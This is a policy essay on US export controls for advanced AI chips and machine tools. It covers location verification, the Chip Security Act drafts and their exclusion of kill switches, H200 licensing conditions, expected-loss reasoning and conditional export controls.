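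Location tracking, the simpler system, has an advantage when a move is lawful. Suppose BIS lets a company move its servers from Kuala Lumpur to Tokyo but nobody updates the register. A location check would produce a false alert, which an official might resolve by phone. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

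The mistake would have worse consequences if the device itself enforced the register. IAPS describes region locking, in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. A region-locked server in Tokyo could sit idle until someone corrected the entry. IAPS also describes a milder version that would slow the connections between chips while the owner explained what had happened.

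For a machine tool, the manufacturer could use a motion sensor instead of a distant server. The machine would lock when someone moved it, and a representative would unlock it after confirming the new address. The sensor would detect a move across town, which a timed reply would miss, but it would stop production if the factory rearranged its floor without telling the manufacturer.

### The Chip Security Act

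Congress has focused on verifying where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export.

The 2025 bill would also have required Commerce to study ways to verify what a chip was computing and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips functioned. These resemble the stack's monitoring and kill switch. Neither the Senate bill nor the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) excluded kill switches.

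The exclusion appeared two months later in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the original text. The draft said that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing, like region locking, makes a device work only in permitted places. The draft also extended the deadline to one year and allowed alternatives to ping-based checks, such as audits at the customer's site.

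Under this wording, the Act would not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it would not forbid the department from requiring one under another law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill history on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military. The revised version kept the principle behind the exclusion. *Action Alert* (2026), in which the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill, describes a rule that the required mechanisms must not affect how advanced chips function.

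Under the committee's version, Commerce could choose inspections instead of ping-based checks. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the text called for "periodic" inspections but did not require them to be random or at short notice. This criticism is sensible because a company that knows when an inspector is coming can bring missing servers back for the day or remove other evidence.

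In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the phrase about kill switches and geofencing. It also said that the Act would not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that needed physical changes to hardware. It dropped the studies of chip workloads and of altering smuggled chips.

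The June version also had a narrower aim. Its security mechanisms had to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce chose. A chip that stayed in Malaysia but passed to an unapproved company would not necessarily fail that test. However, Commerce could record every covered chip's location and current end user and require companies to supply that information. Under the bill, officials would therefore learn about users largely from paperwork, while the stack would also collect evidence from the device.

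Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if its other powers had not adequately addressed competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

A senior House Republican released the final negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the bill. Neither article mentions the exclusion of kill switches, so the June amendment remains the latest clear evidence that the exclusion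 had survived.

The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days.

### Is location enough, and is it ready?

Supporters of location checks argue that even a rough location would be a large improvement. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. An alert would at least give BIS's few overseas officers a reason to visit one data centre before another.

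Location checks would also be less intrusive than the stack. A reply to a landmark server contains a signature and reveals an approximate distance. The stack's records might include the path of a cutting tool and the hours a particular employee worked. IAPS describes location verification as a way for owners to make claims that others can check, rather than as invasive monitoring by a regulator. That description fits less well if the law requires the replies, but they would still reveal very little.

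Location checks could also be introduced sooner. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that they could take as little as six months to implement, while CNAS allowed 18 months to four years to close the security gaps in AI chips. The comparison is slightly unfair to the stack, because a location check also needs a private key that the owner cannot extract, and some of the work CNAS had in mind would protect that key. But a government could start with the key's existing protection and improve it later.

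In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had privately reacted to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

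Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about the conversation. Still, the H100 demonstration makes Foster's account plausible. It also makes the association's word "infeasible" look wrong for a basic check, though "untested" is fair if it refers to a system covering large numbers of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. It could help an honest company find a missing server, but it is optional, and a smuggler would have no reason to switch it on.

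Nvidia has at least become more open about chip smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that people were probably smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

Even IAPS, which favours location checks, accepts that moderately or highly capable adversaries could manipulate a delay-based system. It expects the checks to discourage most others, and thinks a central chip register would make large-scale spoofing impractical for almost anyone except a government. That exception matters because the Chinese government is one of the adversaries the controls target. As with other attacks on the secure chip, extracting keys would be much harder for a smuggler with 10,000 chips than for the owner of a single milling machine.

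CSET expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. It suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one. It also recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A trial period seems the right response to the industry's complaint, provided that BIS also pays people to try to cheat the system.

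Security critics worry more about what location tracking might lead to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that policymakers could later require kill switches. It cites proposals from the research organisations CNAS and RAND, including one for chips that would do only a limited amount of processing before the user had to renew a licence. A timed location check needs no such mechanism, since the chip only has to sign a number. But a government that already required chips to report in regularly would have less to build if it later wanted to switch them off.

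## How the stack differs from blanket export denials

Location checks and the stack are ways of supervising a product after the government has allowed its export. A blanket denial instead blocks exports to a whole country or class of buyers, regardless of the end user, so a maker of airliner parts is refused just as a missile company is.

Reinsch and Benson hoped the stack would make blanket export denials less necessary. In the early Cold War, the United States and its NATO allies wanted to keep critical technology from the Soviet Union as a whole. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials moved towards judging individual end users, although CSIS notes that the older approach never disappeared entirely. Reinsch and Benson wanted to avoid a return to denying technology to whole countries.

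### Blanket denials and their alternatives

The main policies differ in how much a buyer's own record can matter.

| Policy | Can a trustworthy buyer get a licence? | Example from US controls on China |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket denial | No | The ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the December 2026 defence bill, if it becomes law |
| Presumption of denial | Rarely, because officials start from refusal and the applicant has to change their minds | Blackwell chips under the rules in force in early December 2026 |
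| List of barred companies | Yes, unless the buyer is on the list | Huawei, which is on BIS's Entity List |
| Case-by-case review | Possibly, because officials weigh each sale without a starting presumption | Nvidia's H200 chips since January 2026 |

Evidence from the stack would be most useful in case-by-case review. It might also help an applicant overcome a presumption of denial, but it could not change the result under a blanket denial.

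A presumption of denial can work much like a blanket denial because companies don't bother to apply. For this reason, BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year when it moved the H200 to case-by-case review.

### The rules on AI chips for China

The change came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. It covers chips already on sale in the United States with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of data-centre chips, is too powerful.

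To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to provide nine certifications, which cover:

- the chip's performance and the number already shipped to American customers;
- supply, to show that the exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- quantity, since exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States, measured by total TPP;
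- end use, which must not be military or connected with intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work;
- the recipient's procedures for checking its own customers;
- any remote users in China and certain other countries;
- cloud services, whose operators may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission;
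- physical security at the recipient's site;
- testing of a sample from every shipment by an independent American laboratory.

None of these conditions requires a new feature in the chip. The laboratory can confirm a chip's speed before export, but it can't confirm how the chip is used in Shanghai.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

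### The case for replacing denials

The argument for using the stack in place of some broad denials has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments use broad denials partly because officials cannot see what end users do after delivery.
2. The stack would show them.
3. Officials could act on what it showed.
4. Buyers would accept a product that contained it.
5. The government could therefore allow some exports that it now refuses.

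Poor visibility is certainly one reason for refusals, including those for machine tools that officials thought too sensitive for quarterly reporting. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress similarly explains that officials had to restrict AI chip sales to countries that smugglers might use, as well as to China, because they could not reliably detect smuggling. The controls covered China and a few other countries in 2022, but by 2025 some form of restriction applied to all but 18 countries.

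Better visibility into what buyers do could help with only some of the nine H200 conditions, though. Five concern the end use, the recipient's customers or its security, and the stack might provide better evidence on those. The other four concern the chips' performance, or whether China is getting too many of them at the expense of American customers, and even a perfect record of what each buyer did would not show whether those are met.

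How much the stack would reveal about a product's use depends on the product. It could reveal more about a milling machine's work than about an AI chip's, because workload attestation still needs research. BIS relaxed its H200 policy without requiring any data from the chips after delivery, so its decision to allow more exports did not depend on getting more information about how the chips were used.

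In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026), Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales to China would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

Officials would also have to be willing to act on the stack's alerts. BIS may not have enough staff to review them, but political pressure could matter as much. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that is right, a worrying production log might not stop a sale that senior officials wanted. And if Congress had ordered BIS to refuse a sale, a clean log would not help the company.

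Besides privacy concerns, buyers may be deterred by the sales contract, which CSIS notes might limit their right to sue after a mistaken shutdown. Still, companies told CSIS that they would include the stack if the extra exports were worth more than the cost of compliance. A large manufacturer that hopes to sell hundreds of machines can meet that condition more easily than a small one that sells five.

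A company's willingness to buy may not be enough for an export to go ahead. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but the Chinese government then restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was admitting its first H200s under its own import licences. Each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

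By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why or for how long.

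A government that limits chip imports to avoid depending on the United States would presumably be even less willing to accept chips that the US government could turn off.

So the conclusion holds for some exports, provided that officials' concern is the end user, the product can record something useful, and neither the buyer nor the buyer's government has a better alternative. Machine tools meet these conditions better than AI chips for China do.

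### An expected-loss calculation

Suppose that selling a milling machine is worth 1 to the United States. There is a 5 percent chance that the buyer will misuse it, which would do harm of 50. The expected loss is

0.05 × 50 = 2.5

This is more than the benefit, so BIS refuses. If the stack would prevent 80 percent of the harm, the expected loss falls to

2.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

and BIS can approve. But if misuse would do harm of 500, the expected loss is 25 without the stack and 5 with it, and BIS should still refuse.

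More generally, if B is the benefit, p the chance of misuse and H the harm, the stack has to prevent at least

1 − B / (p × H)

of the harm to make the sale worthwhile. That is 60 percent when the harm is 50 and 96 percent when it is 500. The more dangerous the product, the closer to perfect the stack has to be. This counts against using it for the most sensitive goods, which is where Microsoft and OpenAI proposed to use it.

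The stack could also prevent 80 percent of misuse without preventing 80 percent of the harm. It would be better at stopping a company trying to make extra money than at stopping a government with its own laboratories, which might do far more damage. The next example keeps the 5 percent chance of misuse and the average harm of 50, but treats the company and the government separately.

| Kind of misuse | Chance | Harm | Expected loss without the stack | Share the stack prevents | Expected loss with the stack |
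|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company diverts the machine for profit | 4% | 25 | 1.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| A government takes it for a weapons programme | 1% | 150 | 1.5 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Both | 5% | 50 on average | 2.5 | | 1.25 |

The stack still prevents 80 percent of misuse (3.8 of the 4 percentage points in the first row and 0.2 of the 1 point in the second), but only half of the harm. The remaining loss of 1.25 exceeds the benefit, so BIS should refuse.

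These figures are invented. Nobody has measured how much harm a working stack would prevent, which is the most important number in the calculation, so an official who approved a sale because of the stack would be guessing at it.

### When the capability is the problem

The calculation assumes that a sale does harm only if the buyer breaks the rules. But a government may want to deny a rival the capability, whoever the user is. A Chinese company could use AI chips as its licence allowed and still train better engineers, attract more investment, and narrow the gap with American companies. If lawful use caused a loss of 1.2 in the first example, the total with the stack would be 1.7, and BIS should refuse the sale even though the stack worked as promised.

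American policy already reflects this concern. The H200 rule limits how many of the chips can go to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule's conditions are partly meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States.

The AI Overwatch Act, a proposal to give Congress more control over AI chip exports, would go further. Under the version that Representative Brian Mast offered in the U.S. House in June 2026, BIS would have to certify to Congress, before approving a sale to China, that the sale would not harm America's lead in total installed processing power. The stack could help to count the chips sold, but it could not reduce the processing power they add to China's total.

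Reinsch and Benson argue that a country can compete by running faster or by tripping its competitor, and that running faster works better in the long run. If controls are too tight, American companies lose revenue they need to develop their next products. This is a reasonable argument against broad denials, but it applies with or without the stack. Someone who thinks China should not have more computing power has no reason to accept chip exports just because the chips can identify their users.

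This objection is much stronger for AI chips than for machine tools, because a few hundred thousand H200s could noticeably increase China's computing capacity, while one more milling machine does little for its aircraft industry as a whole.

### Civilian users who cannot refuse

A civilian company may be honest when it applies for a licence and later receive an order from its government. Mast's June amendment covers countries whose laws require people to assist their military or security services, and countries that pursue "military-civil fusion", the deliberate sharing of technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Before approving a sale to such a country, BIS would have to explain how the licence conditions addressed that threat. It would also have to certify that there were "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer had not helped the country's military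 or intelligence services and would not do so.

The stack is one of the few proposals that could provide such a mechanism, and it might work on a milling machine. If the army ordered an aircraft factory to make missile parts and the factory used the licensed machine, the machine would record the cutter's path. The factory could use another machine, but then the licensed one would not have contributed directly.

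An AI company could comply with a similar order without using the licensed chips again. Suppose it trains a model to write software, which its licence allows. Every login is valid and the chips record an ordinary training run. The army then asks for a copy of the model's weights. The company need only copy the file, though this breaks the H200 rule's condition on transferring weights if the company runs a cloud service and the army is not a disclosed user.

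A licence condition also gives the company little protection, because the company would have to choose between disobeying the US government and disobeying its own. BIS could block further chip sales to it, but the company's own government could presumably punish it more severely.

### Foreign suppliers and allied rules

A product has foreign availability if buyers can get a comparable one from a supplier outside the controls. In that case, an American manufacturer that has to include the stack may lose the sale to that supplier.

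CSIS warns that unduly tight American controls on night-vision goggles helped foreign manufacturers expand. It also points to a "designing out" problem in commercial communications satellites, where foreign companies avoided American products so they wouldn't have to deal with American rules.

Reinsch and Benson use these examples to show what might happen if the government required the stack, but neither involved a built-in monitoring system. The examples are at least as good an argument against blanket denials, since a customer who cannot buy an American product has more reason to find another supplier than one who can buy it but must use a fingerprint reader.

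Foreign availability also lowers the value of refusing. In the first calculation, suppose a refused buyer has a 70 percent chance of getting an equally good machine elsewhere, without any controls. Refusing then prevents only 30 percent of the expected loss of 2.5, or 0.75, and gives up a sale worth 1, so BIS should approve the sale even without the stack. If it insisted on the stack and the buyer went to a foreign supplier, the United States would lose the sale and learn nothing about how the buyer used the machine.

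The stack is therefore easiest to impose when buyers have few other suppliers, but that is also when a denial works best. So the stack would be both acceptable to buyers and better than a denial for only a fairly narrow range of products.

CSIS is inconsistent about how much foreign availability matters. It stresses the issue when discussing whether to require the stack, then concludes that it is unlikely to be a major concern because so few products are involved. But even a manufacturer that makes only one sensitive machine will care a great deal if a competitor sells a similar machine without the stack.

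CSIS's better reply is that allies could harmonise their rules so that all similar products included the stack or something like it. But in Germany and the Netherlands, legal authority for national-security export controls was tied to lists agreed by many countries, so they could not easily control an item that only Washington was worried about. The Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the groups that draw up such lists, was divided, particularly over China, and updated its lists too slowly to keep up with technology.

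Reinsch and Benson suggest smaller agreements, each covering one important product and the few countries that make it. Lithography equipment is a promising candidate because the most advanced machines come from one Dutch company, ASML. An agreement on five-axis milling machines would need more countries, and a single producer that stayed out could undermine it.

Allies might also expect the same rights in return. CSIS notes that they could ask for data from the machines they supply to American factories. It also imagines a European government, after a public outcry at home, using a kill switch to disable European-made drones during a covert American operation in the Sahel. CSIS considers this unlikely, but American officials who object to the idea can see why a German manufacturer might not want an American kill switch in its factory.

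Congress has considered a more forceful way to coordinate with allies. The MATCH Act would push them to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that partner countries would have 150 days to align their controls. Negotiators softened the bill so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. The act tries to make allies refuse the same sales, whereas CSIS wanted them to supervise the same products. Both plans depend on governments that may value the exports more than Washington does.

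### Three ways to use the stack in licensing

CSIS gives the government three options:

1. Require the stack as a condition of a licence for goods under certain control entries, such as 2B001 for machine tools or 3B001 for chipmaking equipment.
2. Require particular capabilities, such as limiting access and monitoring use, but let exporters choose the product that provides them.
3. Recommend the stack and count its presence in favour of a licence, while still deciding each application separately.

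CSIS describes the options inconsistently. In its detailed discussion, the second option is to state that applications with these capabilities would have a better chance of approval, which is almost the same as the third. In its conclusion, the third option is a recommendation with no explicit link to approvals, but Reinsch and Benson then favour taking the stack into account.

Requiring the stack would be the simplest option to understand, and no exporter could undercut another American company by leaving it out. It would also give foreign competitors the clearest advantage. CSIS adds that the government does not normally endorse a private company's product and that creating a market for one is not BIS's job. The objection is sensible, particularly since Microsoft proposed the approach and paid for the report.

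BIS could avoid that problem by requiring capabilities, using a standard that several products could meet, as governments do for encryption. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act in the U.S. House of Representatives took this approach to location, requiring a "chip security mechanism" without naming a product. But someone has to write the standard and test whether each product meets it.

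CSIS considers the third option the most likely and expects it to meet the least resistance, but this option gives manufacturers the weakest incentive to adopt the stack. A manufacturer has to build the chip into a machine during production, perhaps long before it knows who the buyer will be. If BIS says only that the stack will help an application, the manufacturer cannot tell whether it will help enough to pay for itself. To judge that, manufacturers would need BIS to publish some indication of how much weight it gives the stack, or to approve enough sales to show a pattern.

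A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions, could make a voluntary system more attractive. CSIS suggests that a manufacturer that voluntarily included the stack could claim this protection when exporting sensitive products, but does not say which violations the protection would cover.

A safe harbour that required only installing the stack would be too generous, because a manufacturer could ignore every alert and still escape punishment if a machine turned up in a missile factory. It would make more sense to protect only companies that had also reviewed the data and promptly reported anything suspicious. That would reduce the manufacturer's conflict of interest, because reporting a customer would also protect the manufacturer from legal action. Small manufacturers would find the protection harder to obtain.

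### Conditional export controls on AI chips

Burga's later proposal for AI chips offers a more definite reward. Under conditional export controls, the restrictions on a product would depend on how well its design protects it from smuggling and misuse. BIS would announce the properties it wanted, giving companies a reason to develop them.

Burga's proposal was designed to work with rules that BIS issued in January 2025, which let a company in many countries buy up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent each year without a licence. The proposal would lower that limit to 200 in less trusted countries and those suspected of diverting chips, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certification. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules, so the proposal could not take effect as written, but BIS could apply the same idea to other limits.

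To earn the certification, a chip would need at least one of two features. The first, accepted from 60 days after the rule's publication, would let BIS and the exporter regularly verify that the chip had not moved to a forbidden country. The second, accepted from ten months after publication, would be a way to make the chip much less useful for forbidden activities, for example by revoking its operating licence and slowing its connections to other chips. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and be expensive to defeat. Chip companies would have to prove that their designs worked, which would spare BIS some of the testing. Exporters would have to report any sign that someone had defeated the protection, and BIS could revoke the certification.

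The main advantage of Burga's proposal over the CSIS proposal is that a failure would do less damage. A buyer who defeated the CSIS stack could end up with a machine that BIS would otherwise have refused. Burga would first reduce the limit for ordinary chips, so buyers who defeated the certified ones would have no more chips than the original rules allowed.

However, a lower limit would be only a modest obstacle to smugglers. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars to set up, according to rebuilding.tech. To buy 17,000 chips, a smuggler would need ten shell companies under the higher limit and 85 under the lower one. At Burga's price of about $25,000 a chip, the order would cost $425 million, so the 75 extra companies would add very little to the total, though they would give investigators more to find.

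Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. Large American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard and advertise the fact. This is good evidence that companies will adopt a security feature in return for easier exports. It is weaker evidence that such a feature would work in a chip, because someone who steals encrypted data does not have the key, while the owner of an AI chip has the whole device to experiment on.

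rebuilding.tech rules out using these mechanisms to justify exports to China or Russia because their governments might be able to defeat them. Burga would use them for allies and neutral countries that face restrictions mainly because of smuggling. Broad controls on those countries are a response to poor visibility, so the argument for replacing them is strongest there.

### The December 2026 defence bill

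The December 2026 defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), combines the Chip Security Act's tracking with export denial. It also includes language from the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months. An earlier version set the period at two years, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

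BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips, but it can still make an exception or relax its policy, as it did for the H200. Under the ban, it would have to refuse every Chinese buyer, however good the evidence.

For less powerful chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a proposed licence, Faisal reported. Mast's June version would also have cancelled existing licences for China and required BIS to refuse all new ones within one business day. The refusals would have continued until two weeks after the government sent Congress a strategy on AI competition. That strategy would have had to assess whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, which is again a question of foreign availability. Reports on the December bill do not mention the cancellations or the temporary freeze.

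The two policies are compatible because they apply to different buyers. A ban on sales to China gives smugglers a reason to buy through Malaysia or Singapore. Tracking the chips sold in those countries makes the ban harder to evade, and could also make officials more comfortable about allowing sales there. This combination is close to Burga's approach, but it is not what CSIS had in mind for China, because under it Chinese companies couldn't buy Blackwell chips even if they accepted monitoring.

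According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

The June version of the AI Overwatch Act would have given chip designers little reason to develop the stack for China. It required BIS to refuse licences for any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's. A new chip at or above that threshold would have been banned however good its built-in controls were, while the older H200 could still have qualified for a licence after the freeze.

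If the defence bill becomes law, officials may not learn much from chip tracking before they have to decide what follows the Blackwell ban. The June version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce its requirements. If the final law keeps that deadline, officials could have as little as six months of data from the new mechanisms when the ban expires.
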